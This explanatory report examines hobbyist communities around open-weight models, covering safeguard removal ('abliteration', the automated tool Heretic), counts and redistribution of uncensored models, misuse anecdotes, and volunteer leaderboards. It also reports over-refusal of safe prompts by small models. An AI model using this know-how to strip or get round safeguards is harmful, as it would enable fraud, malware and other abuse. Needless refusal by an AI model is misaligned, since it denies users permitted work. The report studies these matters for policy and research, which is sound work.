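# Hobbyist local-model communities as informal red-teamers of open-weight AI models

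## Who are the hobbyists, and what would make their work red-teaming?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numerical parameters set by training, are public, so anyone can download, run and change it. Meta, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and many smaller developers publish models this way. Many amateurs run these models on their own computers, compare them, alter them and share the altered versions. They are hobbyists because they probe or modify models mainly outside paid work for a developer, a university or a security firm. Hobbyists and professionals overlap, however. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models at home, and found that casual users and enthusiasts posted alongside industry practitioners and that quite a few members sold custom models or set them up for businesses.

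Red-teaming means deliberately testing a system for harmful failures so that someone can act on them. Large developers pay staff and contractors to do it before a release. Hobbyists also test models constantly, and a common defence of open release is that their testing amounts to free red-teaming on a scale no company could afford. That defence depends mostly on whether someone can act on what they find. Many people discover that a model fails, but it is much less clear that anyone who could do something about the failure hears of it, or that users end up with a better model.

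### What a download allows, and what the developer gives up

The most basic use of downloaded weights is to run them on one's own hardware. A model run this way is called a local model, and its developer cannot see or control how it is used. The usual obstacle is memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, needs 140 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary graphics card holds. Quantization reduces this by storing the weights with less precision. At 4 bits each, the same model needs about 35 gigabytes. The model loses some quality, and people have to test it to find out how much.

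This matters because many hobbyists use the compressed copy. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that fits on a top-end laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. The best model's score on one composite index of ability rose from 10 to 47 between May 2024 and May 2026. The model that scored 47 was heavily quantized, so it differed slightly from the version its developer tested.

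Besides running a model, a person can train it further on new data to produce a fine-tune. Methods that need less computing power leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on file called an adapter. Merging combines the weights of two or more related models into one without any training. Anyone with the weights can also inspect the model by reading the numbers inside it at each step as it produces an answer, which a customer of a closed chatbot cannot do. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the main potential benefits of open models to this freedom to access, inspect and alter them.

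The same freedom extends to safeguards, the training or filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards without changing its weights, so each user has to supply one. Safeguard removal is a lasting change to the weights that stops the model from refusing, so people who download the altered model don't need a jailbreak. Hobbyists call one form of removal "abliteration", and they call the models they publish this way "uncensored".

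A company that serves a model from its own machines can log requests, close accounts, add a filter or swap in a new version overnight for every user at once, but it can do none of this for local copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, places the loss of control at publication, and researchers often say that open weights have no "undo button". A developer can still take down its own page or require people to apply before downloading, but these measures have limits. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, report that when Meta turned down some applicants for its Llama 3 weights, other users in the discussion threads pointed them to copies uploaded elsewhere.

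Once people download an open-weight model, its developer cannot recall or update their copies. People usually discuss this as a misuse problem, but it also prevents the developer from repairing flaws in those copies. The operator of a hosted model can find failures in its own logs, while the developer of an open-weight model knows only what users choose to report about the copies they run.

### Where they gather

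Hobbyist work on image models took off in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, and work on language models followed in early 2023. That February, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted a copy that anyone could download. In March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that runs such models on ordinary computers. The forum r/LocalLLaMA, still named after Meta's model, dates from the same month, according to *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models* (2024). Meta licensed Llama 2 for most commercial uses that summer, other companies released open models of their own, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which came close to the best closed systems of the time. Use then shifted towards Chinese models. Hugging Face (2026), the company that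 runs the main site for sharing models, attributed 41% of the past year's downloads to them, and Constellation Research, an analyst firm, quotes a later Hugging Face count of 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family.

r/LocalLLaMA is where people argue about new releases, post home-made benchmarks, compare quantizations and announce their own projects. TokenFeed, a small news site, reported that it had passed 500,000 members, though joining takes one click. A better measure of activity comes from Lee and colleagues, who collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, after removing bots and deleted material. The comments came from 61,408 people. In the threads that the researchers sampled for close study, at least half the participants had written a single comment. So the number of people who contribute regularly is a small fraction of the headline figure.

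Hugging Face is the main model hub, a site where people publish and download models. It had 13 million users in 2025, and theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* reports 2.96 million public model repositories by August 2026. According to *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024), nobody has to review a model before it goes public. Each model has a page with a description and a "Community" tab, where users can open discussions or propose changes.

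Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that 2,875 models accounted for about half of all downloads from the hub between June 2020 and August 2025, so most of its millions of repositories have hardly any users. They also found that intermediaries between developers and users account for a growing share of downloads. Models from individuals with no listed affiliation rose from about 17% of downloads in the years up to 2022 to 39% in 2025. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads, so many users don't get their copy from the company that trained the model.

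GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, has the most orderly channel for reporting problems. Its "issues" are public reports attached to a project, which the maintainers can answer, assign and close. Hugging Face opened a separate forum for general questions in 2020, partly to keep its GitHub issues for bug reports and feature requests. Issues mostly concern software, however. A crash in llama.cpp can be reported to that project, while a fault in a model's weights may have no obvious place to be reported, although some developers keep repositories for their models too.

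Hobbyists use Discord servers, which are private or semi-private chat rooms, to get quick technical help and try things out together. The moderators of r/LocalLLaMA opened a new server because a former moderator had deleted the previous official one, along with any findings members had shared there. The new server has a bot that lets members test open models on the spot.

Roleplay forums, such as the subreddit for the character-chat program SillyTavern, draw people who hold very long conversations with fictional characters. These users judge models by how well they write and how rarely they break the scene, and much of the demand for uncensored models comes from them. Lee and colleagues mention horror fiction and erotic roleplay among the uses that r/LocalLLaMA members gave for these models.

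### The many-eyes argument

The claim that all these people make open models safer comes from an argument about open-source software, best known through Eric Raymond's line from the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The argument is that when code is public, many people with different skills and interests read it. A bug that baffles one reader is obvious to another, who reports or repairs it, and everyone gets the repaired version.

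Even in software, this has a mixed record. The Heartbleed bug sat for two years in OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library that much of the internet relied on, before researchers reported it in 2014. Every affected site then still had to install the fix.

Models fit the argument less well than code does. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) warned that open weights are no cure-all for accountability, and their 2026 law review article argues for looking at the openness of each component separately instead of treating "open" as all or nothing. Nobody can find a flaw by reading billions of weights the way a programmer can find a faulty line of code, so people mostly find flaws by prompting the model and watching what comes out. Models are also repaired differently from code. Choksi and colleagues note that developers typically release a model as the finished output of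 a training run and rarely update it, and that outsiders' contributions on Hugging Face tend to improve the documentation rather than the model.

For the many-eyes argument to hold for open-weight models, four things have to be true of a given flaw:

1. Someone looks.
2. They look at what matters.
3. They tell someone able to act.
4. The fix reaches users.

Of the 1.12 million Hugging Face models that Choksi and colleagues examined, 8.5% had at least one comment or proposed change. Those that did drew about two participants on average, and activity lasted around six weeks. These figures undercount the people examining models, since people also talk on Reddit and Discord, and much testing is never written up. Major releases get more attention, with thousands of people testing them for a week or two.

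 The obscure fine-tune with a few hundred downloads is another matter.

In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 662 discussion threads from the Hugging Face pages of 38 popular models. The most common topics were getting permission to download a model and getting it to run. They counted 22 mentions of garbled or otherwise abnormal output and 14 bug reports. Bias came up twice, as did content moderation, mostly from users who found the restrictions too strict. The sample leans towards technical talk because the researchers left out models whose pages consisted mainly of political argument, including a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the company Perplexity had retrained to answer questions the original censored. Even so, a developer looking for reports of harmful failures on these pages would find very few.

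Security researchers use "disclosure" to mean telling the developer, the host or the public about a flaw in enough detail that they can act on it. Who can act depends on the flaw. The maintainers of llama.cpp can repair llama.cpp, and whoever uploaded a botched quantization can replace it. With open weights, unlike closed ones, the person who finds a flaw can sometimes train it away and publish the result. Lee and colleagues often saw r/LocalLLaMA members fix problems themselves. When software updates kept breaking old model files, members rallied behind a more stable file format, and one of them built a separate version of llama.cpp designed for stability. These fixes fit the many-eyes argument, but the gaps that Lee and colleagues list are missing model sizes, missing tests, incompatible files and unpublished code, not harmful output.

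A mitigation, a change that removes a flaw or reduces the harm it can do, also may not reach the people who need it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models. One fairly modest tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 descendants over five generations. If IBM corrected the original, none of the 146 would change. The maker of each would have to redo the work on the corrected version, and many will have lost interest by then. Choksi and colleagues describe hobbyists as nomadic, moving in a herd from each release to the next, so a fix in the next model may reach the keenest users within weeks, but it would help least those who installed a model once and never replaced it.

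Since a flaw has to clear all four hurdles, the chances multiply. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that hobbyists examine 90% of the models that matter, notice half the serious flaws in those, and get 30% of what they notice to someone able to act, and that the resulting fix reaches 40% of users. The combined figure is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 5%. Raising the first number to 100% brings it only to 6%. Past a certain point, the size of the crowd isn't what limits the result, though additional hobbyists would help more if they differed from the existing ones and looked for different things.

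### One flaw, followed through

A hypothetical company called Larkfield publishes a small model called Heron. When users ask how much of a common fever medicine to give a child, Heron often presents the total for a whole day as a single dose.

Thousands of people download Heron in its first week. They ask it for code, stories and logic puzzles, and it does well. If Heron had been someone's weekend fine-tune with two commenters, the flaw would probably have gone unnoticed.

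A nurse who runs models as a hobby asks Heron the medicine question because she knows the answer, and Heron gets it wrong. She is using a 4-bit copy from a repackaging group, so the fault could lie in the compression or in her chat program's settings. She then borrows time on a bigger machine and puts the question to the original weights twenty times. She gets the dangerous answer fourteen times, which is evidence about Heron itself.

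She posts on a forum that Heron is hopeless at medicine. The post does well, and most of the replies recommend other models. Someone raises it with the repackaging group, which checks its file and correctly reports that the file is a faithful copy. Nobody at Larkfield has heard a thing. Only when another member puts the twenty answers, the exact version and the settings on Larkfield's own page can an engineer there reproduce the problem, and at that point the nurse's evening of tinkering has become red-teaming. (At least nobody wants a wrong dose. If she had found a weak safeguard, some of the forum's readers would have been pleased to learn of it.)

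Larkfield retrains the model and publishes Heron 1.1 a month later. Anyone who downloads it from the company's page gets the right dose. But repackaged copies of the first version are still online, as are sixty fine-tunes, including a parenting assistant built into a phone app. Larkfield doesn't know who uses these versions and can't send those users an update. A father who has the app but has never heard of Heron still gets the wrong dose.

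## How many uncensored models do hobbyists make, and where do those models go?

Few researchers track what hobbyists upload, but three studies published between August 2025 and September 2026 tried to count the uncensored models on Hugging Face. Their totals were 11,598, 8,608 and 12,360. Each study counted something different, so the similar totals don't confirm one another. The number of models that somebody stripped of safeguards is a good deal smaller than any of the three.

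### What the totals contain

The simplest way to count uncensored models is to search for the words people use to describe them. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) used a script to search the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for 18 terms, including variants of "uncensored" and "unfiltered". By 9 September 2025, the script had found 8,608 repositories (folders with their own pages, usually holding one model each), excluding image generators, speech systems and the like. Two of the terms were spellings of "roleplay", so the total includes some models built for fiction whose makers may have left the safeguards in place. It also includes unclear cases.

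A keyword search also misses any model whose page doesn't use the words. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, avoided this problem by tracing where models come from. They built a graph of 17,104 candidate language models and 1,309 datasets, with links showing, for example, which dataset a model was trained on or which models it was merged or compressed from. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as censored, based on the models' pages, and trained a neural network to label the rest. If a page doesn't mention safeguards but lists an uncensored parent and a training set full of harmful material, the network will probably label the model uncensored. It correctly classified about 99% of the labelled models held back from training, against 74% for keyword matching. It found 11,598 uncensored models as of July 2025.

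But Lin and colleagues defined "uncensored" broadly. They counted any model that lacks proper filtering and can produce harmful content, even if it never had safeguards to remove. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the French company Mistral AI published itself. Seven of the top ten are developers' own releases, from either Mistral AI or the non-profit research group EleutherAI. Downloads of these seven show almost nothing about demand for hobbyists' work, yet they make up about 73 million, or roughly 40%, of the 179 million downloads that the study's average implies for the whole list.

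*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, comes closest to answering how many uncensored models people make, because it separates originals from copies. The company combined 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, with a full crawl of 15 accounts known to be prolific, and found 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted them and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026, were 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets.

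The best available estimate is about 3,500 original uncensored models in 26 months, but it could be well off in either direction. GPT-5 sorted each candidate once, no human checked the results, and 10a Labs did not measure how often the sorting was wrong. If GPT-5 was wrong about even one in ten of the candidates it rejected, the total would be more than 500 too low. The search also covered only public pages on Hugging Face, and it could miss a model with an empty description and a name that doesn't make clear it is uncensored.

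Journalists published further counts in 2026, and these are lower although they are later. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story from May, reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gave a figure of more than 6,500 for July, this time for models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". (Heretic is a tool that automates the removal of safeguards.)

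| Source | Total | Date | What the total counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | July 2025 | Language models without working safeguards, including copies and models that never had any |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | September 2025 | Repositories that match a keyword, "roleplay" among them |
| 10a Labs | 12,360 | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals, compressed copies, merges and datasets, as sorted by GPT-5 |
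| 10a Labs | 3,471 | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals only |
| Michigan Public | Over 6,000 | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated |
| Stokel-Walker | Over 6,500 | July 2026 | Models with one of three tags |

The drop from 12,360 to 6,500 doesn't show that the supply halved between March and July, because the 6,500 is a tag count, which omits models whose uploaders didn't add the tag and models no longer on the site. It also includes compressed copies. If copies outnumber originals among the tagged models by the same ratio as in the 10a Labs data, fewer than 2,000 of the 6,500 are originals.

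Either way, uncensored models are a tiny share of the models on Hugging Face. The site's *Models* page listed 3.19 million models in late October 2026, so 6,500 would be about 0.2% of them. But they are easier to find than that share suggests. Three of the top twenty models on the site's trending list that month were advertised as uncensored or abliterated, and two of those were listed with well over a million downloads each.

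### Do they do what the label promises?

Uploaders can label any model "uncensored", so the label needs checking. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests, and used GPT-5 to judge whether each model complied at least in part. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified models with 80.0%.

Another figure for the modified models, 74.1%, is also in circulation, and 10a Labs cites it. It comes from the preprint that Sokhansanj posted in September 2025, where the matching figure for unmodified models was 18.8%. The preprint relied on a different AI grader. For the journal version, Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers by hand and compared several graders against those labels. The earlier grader agreed with the human verdict on compliance 89.0% of the time and GPT-5 agreed 99.7% of the time, so 80.0% is the better number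 to quote. (One person wrote the categories and labelled all the answers, which probably makes the agreement look a little tidier than it would with several judges.)

Compliance varies widely around the average, from 35% to 96% among the uncensored models in the preprint's individual results. The model at 35% refused more often than an unmodified DeepSeek model, which complied with 41% of the requests. Comparing a model with its own uncensored version is more informative than comparing group averages. For two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, compliance rose from 4% to 67% and from 12% to 82%. For the DeepSeek model, it rose from 41% to only 59%.

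Which requests count as unsafe is also debatable. More than a quarter of the 50 requests test Chinese regulations, and one asks for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Many people would consider a model better for writing that poem. But the main result doesn't depend on such requests. When asked for plainly harmful instructions, such as scripts for defrauding people, the unmodified models almost never complied, while the modified ones complied more than 75% of the time. The sample is a bigger limitation because it favoured the larger and more recent models in each family. The 80% figure therefore describes fairly prominent models and may not hold for the thousands of others.

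Lin and colleagues ran a similar check, putting 55 harmful questions to 84 models they had classed as uncensored and 22 they had classed as censored. The uncensored models answered 69% of the time and the censored ones 23%. Any reply counted as an answer if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases, so gibberish could count too. But two AI graders also scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the uncensored models averaged above 4 while the censored ones stayed below 2. Alice, a company that sells safety testing to AI developers, tested six models on 110 dangerous prompts before and after safeguard removal and found that all six complied more afterwards. Alice has a commercial interest in alarming results, but its finding agrees with the two academic ones.

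All these tests measure willingness. A model that cheerfully answers a question about chemistry may still get the chemistry wrong.

### Makers and copiers

10a Labs distinguishes between producer accounts, which remove the safeguards, and redistributor accounts, which compress finished models and upload the results under their own names. It found at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers did both. It saw no sign that the groups coordinate, and they don't need to, since a producer's files are public and anyone can compress them.

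Most producers (61%) published only one uncensored model, while 22 accounts made 31% of the originals. Copying is much more concentrated. The three largest redistributors published 2,905, 936 and 364 copies, together 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies.

The operators of the account with 2,905 copies describe themselves as a team. They run a partly automated conversion process and take requests from the public, with about 3,000 request discussions so far. The account with 364 copies belongs to a student who says he is part of the same team, so the three accounts may be only two operations. He has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and uncensored models are a sideline for him.

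Sokhansanj measured concentration by downloads and found it was even higher. Of the 1,303 accounts studied, the top five had 60.6% of the downloads and the top twenty had 85.8%. The article's abstract wrongly gives the first figure as the share of the top 5% of accounts, which would be 65 accounts, and 10a Labs repeats the error. These numbers also don't show who makes uncensored models, because the largest account, with 18.5% of the repositories and 21.5% of the downloads, is the same redistribution team that leads the 10a Labs table.

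Download counts are also a poor measure of the number of users, because Hugging Face doesn't publish figures per person and people often download the same model again when they set up a new machine or rent a fresh server. The 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million for one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The share of downloads that goes to compressed copies is less certain. Sokhansanj finds that they make up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, and concludes that people mostly want the full-precision versions. The 10.1% is almost certainly too low. The script counted any repository without an explicit precision label as uncompressed, and the leading redistributor, which specialises in compressed copies, had more than twice that share of downloads by itself.

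Producers mostly seem to modify whatever is popular. 10a Labs found that models of Chinese origin made up 1% of new uncensored repositories at the start of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and that their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. That is close to the 41% of all downloads that Hugging Face attributed to Chinese models. Sokhansanj found the same shift from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen. Some producers have strong preferences, but 10a Labs found no general turn towards Chinese models for their own sake.

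### Why deleting an account doesn't delete its models

10a Labs reports that each original is repackaged 2.4 times on average (8,164 copies ÷ 3,471 originals = 2.35). Counting the original, a typical uncensored model would have between three and four repositories.

Suppose a hobbyist, Ana, uploads an uncensored model, and Ben and Chloe each convert it and upload their versions. Their pages may link to hers, but their files don't depend on hers, so if Ana's account disappears, two working versions remain. To clear the model from the site, somebody would have to find and delete all three versions, and anyone who had already downloaded one could upload it again.

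Compressed copies of uncensored models answer harmful questions almost as often as the full-size versions. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the compressed models answered 68% of harmful questions, compared with 72% for the models they were made from.

The average number of copies per original can mislead, though. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies made by other people, more than nine each. Without that producer, the remaining 3,279 originals have about 1.9 copies each, and since popular models attract most of the attention, many must have no copies. Those models disappear from the hub when their maker's account does. The ratio is probably a bit high as well, because some copies uploaded since January 2024 will have come from originals published in 2023, which 10a Labs did not count.

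After 10a Labs finished collecting its data, the redistributor with 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face along with all its models. This removed 11% of the copies in the study, leaving 7,228, or 2.1 per original instead of 2.4. 10a Labs says the deleted models persist in other people's copies. This is very likely true of the popular ones, but 10a Labs doesn't say how many of the 936 have a surviving duplicate.

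Other sites also hold copies. Lin and colleagues looked for their 11,598 models on five smaller hubs and found 3,826 (33%) on at least one. These hubs often mirror Hugging Face's catalogue to fill out their own. Many people also install models through Ollama, a program for running local models that has its own library. Deleting a model from Hugging Face doesn't remove it from that library either.

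Because copying is concentrated in a few accounts, 10a Labs also concludes that action against a few redistributors would affect far more of the supply than action against the same number of producers. The arithmetic supports this for existing models, but the effect on future supply is less clear. Converting a model takes far less skill than making a good one, so others could take over if a large redistributor stopped. Roughly a thousand accounts already convert models on a smaller scale.

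### The jump after November 2025

Until late 2025, removing a model's safeguards took some understanding of the model's inner workings or the patience to retrain it. A tool called Heretic then automated the job. According to 10a Labs, producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. These rates imply roughly 1,960 originals before the tool and 1,520 after it, so about 44% of the originals in the study appeared in the last four and a half months. The number of producers rose from around 640 to more than 1,055.

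The timing strongly suggests that the tool caused much of this. No originals made with it appeared in October 2025. In November there were 132, more than half of that month's originals, and in early 2026 the share was 54%.

The tool can't be the whole explanation. If it accounted for 54% of 338 originals a month, the other 46% comes to about 155, still well above the old rate of 89. Some of those 155 may also have been made with the tool, since a fifth of all originals have no recorded method. But output was growing long before the tool existed. Lin and colleagues counted 42 new uncensored models, copies included, in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. The old rate is an average over 22 months of growth, which makes it a low baseline, so comparing it with the months after November exaggerates the tool's effect.

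One producer used the tool to publish uncensored versions of 72 models in 79 days. It's hard to see how anyone could study each model's failures at that pace. Each upload shows that the safeguards on one more model can be removed, but the developers of these models have known that for years. The uploads are also usually released as products for people to use, with no account of what was tested.

### Applications and paid services

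10a Labs searched GitHub to see what people build with uncensored models and found 1,643 applications that use one, recommend one or have one as the default. General chatbots made up 37% of these, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing software 16%. Most of the rest were roleplay, storytelling or coding projects. One family of uncensored models powered 499 of the applications, mainly because it was so easy to install from Ollama's library. Ollama appeared in the instructions of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appeared in 14%.

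The growth in these applications doesn't track the growth in models. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, and most of that rise came before the automated tool. 10a Labs concludes that developers respond much more to how easy a model is to install than to how many models exist. That seems right, although AI coding assistants also made small applications of every kind easier to write during the same period.

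10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or exploiting the absence of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous and had no benign category. A program that summarises someone's documents with an uncensored model would therefore be ambiguous at best, so the 75% figure doesn't measure how many applications were suspicious.

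Lin and colleagues had done a similar count a year earlier and got a much lower figure. Two security professionals spent a week reading GitHub projects and identified 229 that used uncensored models. They judged most benign and 14, about 6%, malicious. They classed eleven of the 14 as "not safe for work" roleplay and three as "not safe for work" storytelling, a label that covers dark and self-harm themes as well as erotic ones. One imitated Hitler, and none was a hacking tool. The rise from 6% to 25% can't be taken as a trend, because the searches and definitions differed and the population had grown a lot. The human reading is more careful, but it is older and covers far fewer projects.

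The 25% is a share of projects and doesn't measure how many people use them. All 1,643 applications together had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, an average of about seven each. One developer maintains two programs advertised as tools for hacking and generating malware, which had 201 and 25 stars. 10a Labs notes that both are conventional applications that give hostile instructions to somebody else's model. The project descriptions don't show whether the programs work.

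Businesses also use hobbyists' uncensored models. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored model from the creator of that popular family and published it. Hobbyist redistributors then produced 73 repackaged versions. The company also sells access to a model altered with the automated tool. Hosted services that offer uncensored models may still be unusual. In October 2025, Sokhansanj looked through the 529 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to many companies' models, and found only one that was uncensored.

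Lin and colleagues identified the models behind 65 consumer websites that advertised uncensored chat, and 52 of those sites used at least one open uncensored model. The most common offering was "not safe for work" roleplay, which 37 of the 52 provided, while ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Almost half were breaking the licence of a model they used, because it didn't allow commercial use.

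One of the services, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users by its community's figures and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. It had renamed its open models so that customers wouldn't recognise them. Journalists reported that users of the service had created roleplay prompts involving child sexual abuse. Muah.AI banned these prompts and began removing them, and some users then looked for ways round the rules.

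### Evidence of misuse

Criminals do discuss uncensored models. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for the names of the models they had identified, and narrowed 16,106 listings to 32 that involved an uncensored model. Twenty of these promoted applications. In the other twelve, more experienced users explained how to set up a free alternative to the paid criminal chatbots. The subjects were erotic roleplay, malicious code and hacking. Thirty-two is a small number for a study of cybercrime, but it is a minimum, because the search would miss sellers who conceal which model their service runs on.

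The makers of WormGPT, the best-known criminal chatbot, claimed it ran on GPT-J-6B. EleutherAI released that model before the current hobbyist scene existed and never trained it to refuse requests. So at least some of the criminal trade cited as an argument against uncensored models began without anyone removing safeguards. Newer models are much more capable than GPT-J, and their developers train them to refuse some requests, so a criminal who wants to use one now has more reason to look for an altered version.

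NPR collected several incidents but called the evidence anecdotal. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that monitors extremist groups, said someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. A user of a cybercrime forum wanted help with scam calls, and another member told them about Heretic. Several people on X said they had made pornography with abliterated models.

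These anecdotes come from online posts, and nobody has shown that the person in the chat room got correct information or had any real plan, or that the would-be scammer followed the advice. They show that people with bad intentions know these models exist and recommend them to one another, but not how often that leads to harm. Better data will be hard to get because nobody can watch what people do with local models.

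Legitimate use is just as hard to measure, because Hugging Face counts all downloads together, whatever their purpose. Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, told NPR that people use models without safeguards to catch criminals and do security research. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre funded by the US government, said that police might use one to simulate a possible attack.

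## What do hobbyists test, and how reliable are their tests?

Hobbyists mostly test whether a new model writes working code, keeps track of a long story or fits in the memory they have, by trying it on their own tasks. Testing safeguards, by checking what a model refuses, is less common. It has its own leaderboards and is harder to do well than it looks.

### What users raise on model pages

The best count of the topics people raise comes from Liu and colleagues, who labelled Hugging Face threads. They started with 1,280 of the most liked, downloaded or trending models, kept those with at least 50 user threads, and removed unsuitable ones by hand. That left 21 general language models and 17 that also handle images, video or sound. They then drew 331 threads at random for each group. Two people labelled every thread with one or more topics, and they mostly agreed before discussing their differences.

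Of the 781 labels, about half (397) concerned getting a model, running it, training it further or understanding its documentation. Permission to download came up 85 times, and another 47 labels were for requests for a DOI, the permanent identifier that academics use in citations. Complaints about output quality came up 53 times, but 31 of those concerned a single community-made image editor. Four labels (0.5%) concerned bias or content moderation.

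The 0.5% probably understates how much users care about safeguards, because complaints about censorship would be most common on the politically charged pages that the study left out.

A dozen threads discussed benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. About half came from users who couldn't reproduce a published score. One user got 66.64 instead of the expected 68.4. A gap that small may only reflect different settings, but developers have an interest in flattering scores, and these users were checking them without pay.

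### Usefulness, compression and needless refusals

Tests of general usefulness range from rerunning a standard benchmark to asking a favourite riddle. Some reveal things that headline scores don't show. One user in the Hugging Face sample complained, citing scores on a factual quiz, that Alibaba had trained Qwen3 235B so heavily on coding and mathematics that a much smaller and older Qwen model had broader knowledge.

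Hobbyists also measure how much quantization degrades a model, since most of them have to choose between a better model and one that fits on their hardware. In a Hugging Face thread called *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, one user shared results for compressed copies of Meta's Llama 3 8B. On a general knowledge test, the 8-bit copy (7.4 gigabytes) scored 65.2, the 4-bit copy (4.3 gigabytes) scored 64.6, and the 3-bit copy scored 62.9. The same user cited a test with about 3,600 human votes, in which preferences for full-precision and 4-bit answers differed by only about 3%. This is probably what hobbyists test best, because they have the hardware and a practical reason to care, and the questions have right answers.

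A third kind of test checks for needless refusals. XSTest, a widely used public test set, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that small models refused between 2.0% and 45.6% of these prompts, depending on the model. Users notice such refusals quickly because they block ordinary work.

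Tests of political censorship and of willingness to answer harmful requests are more contentious. Hobbyists run a well-known leaderboard for each.

### SpeechMap

SpeechMap, a volunteer project funded by donations, tests whether models will help people write contentious speech. A developer known as xlr8harder launched it in April 2025. Its prompts cover political criticism, protest, civil rights, historical narratives and national symbols, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site. An AI judge classifies each reply as complete, evasive or a denial, and a model's score is its percentage of complete replies.

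By a 2026 update, the project had collected 569,000 replies from 269 models, both open and closed, or about 2,100 per model. Around 64% of the replies were complete, 28% were denials and 7% were evasive. Mistral AI had just overtaken xAI at the top of its ranking of developers.

SpeechMap also replaced the judge in the same update, mostly to save money. Grading each model had cost $9.91 with the old judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and cost $0.66 with the new one, xAI's Grok-4.1-fast. SpeechMap first compared several candidates on 400 replies, and most of the candidates agreed with GPT-4o slightly less than 80% of the time. Agreement would probably have been higher on the whole collection, because evasive replies are the hardest to judge and made up about a quarter of the sample, compared with 7% of the collection. When the new judge graded everything again, about 5% of the verdicts changed. Nearly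 all the changes moved a reply into or out of the evasive category, and they mostly cancelled out, so the overall share of complete replies fell by only 0.14 percentage points.

Scores for individual models moved much more. A small Microsoft model gained 10.6 points and Google's Gemma 3 27B lost 8.0, though neither model had changed. A five-point gap between two models on SpeechMap could therefore come from the choice of judge.

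The choice of judge is also awkward because xAI's own models hold most of the top places. SpeechMap's figures show no sign that the new judge favours them, since xAI's overall score moved by no more than a point. Its competitor Anthropic had the largest drop of any developer, from 42.9 to 39.3, though models that already scored badly were the largest group among those whose scores fell. SpeechMap published all this itself and kept the old verdicts for comparison.

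### The UGI Leaderboard

A Hugging Face user called DontPlanToEnd created the UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) Leaderboard. It ranks models on subjects they often refuse to discuss, giving credit both for answering and for getting the facts right. In late 2024 it had about 65 questions, which the author kept private so nobody could train a model on them. It also gave each model a separate willingness score out of ten, which dropped if the model refused or added an ethical disclaimer.

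The author did all this alone, and admitted in a thread titled *Last Update* that they had typed the questions into every model by hand and had fallen behind. They planned a new version with automated testing and more questions.

A user called AphidHf replied to those plans, noting that every willingness score was a rounded multiple of 10/11 and so must rest on only 11 questions. AphidHf argued that nobody could tell a score of 10 from 9.1 or 8.2 with so few questions. Even a wider gap could be due to chance. By a standard statistical test, two equally willing models would show a gap as wide as 11 out of 11 against 8 out of 11 about one time in five. AphidHf recommended around 400 questions, which would reduce the margin of error to half a point or less.

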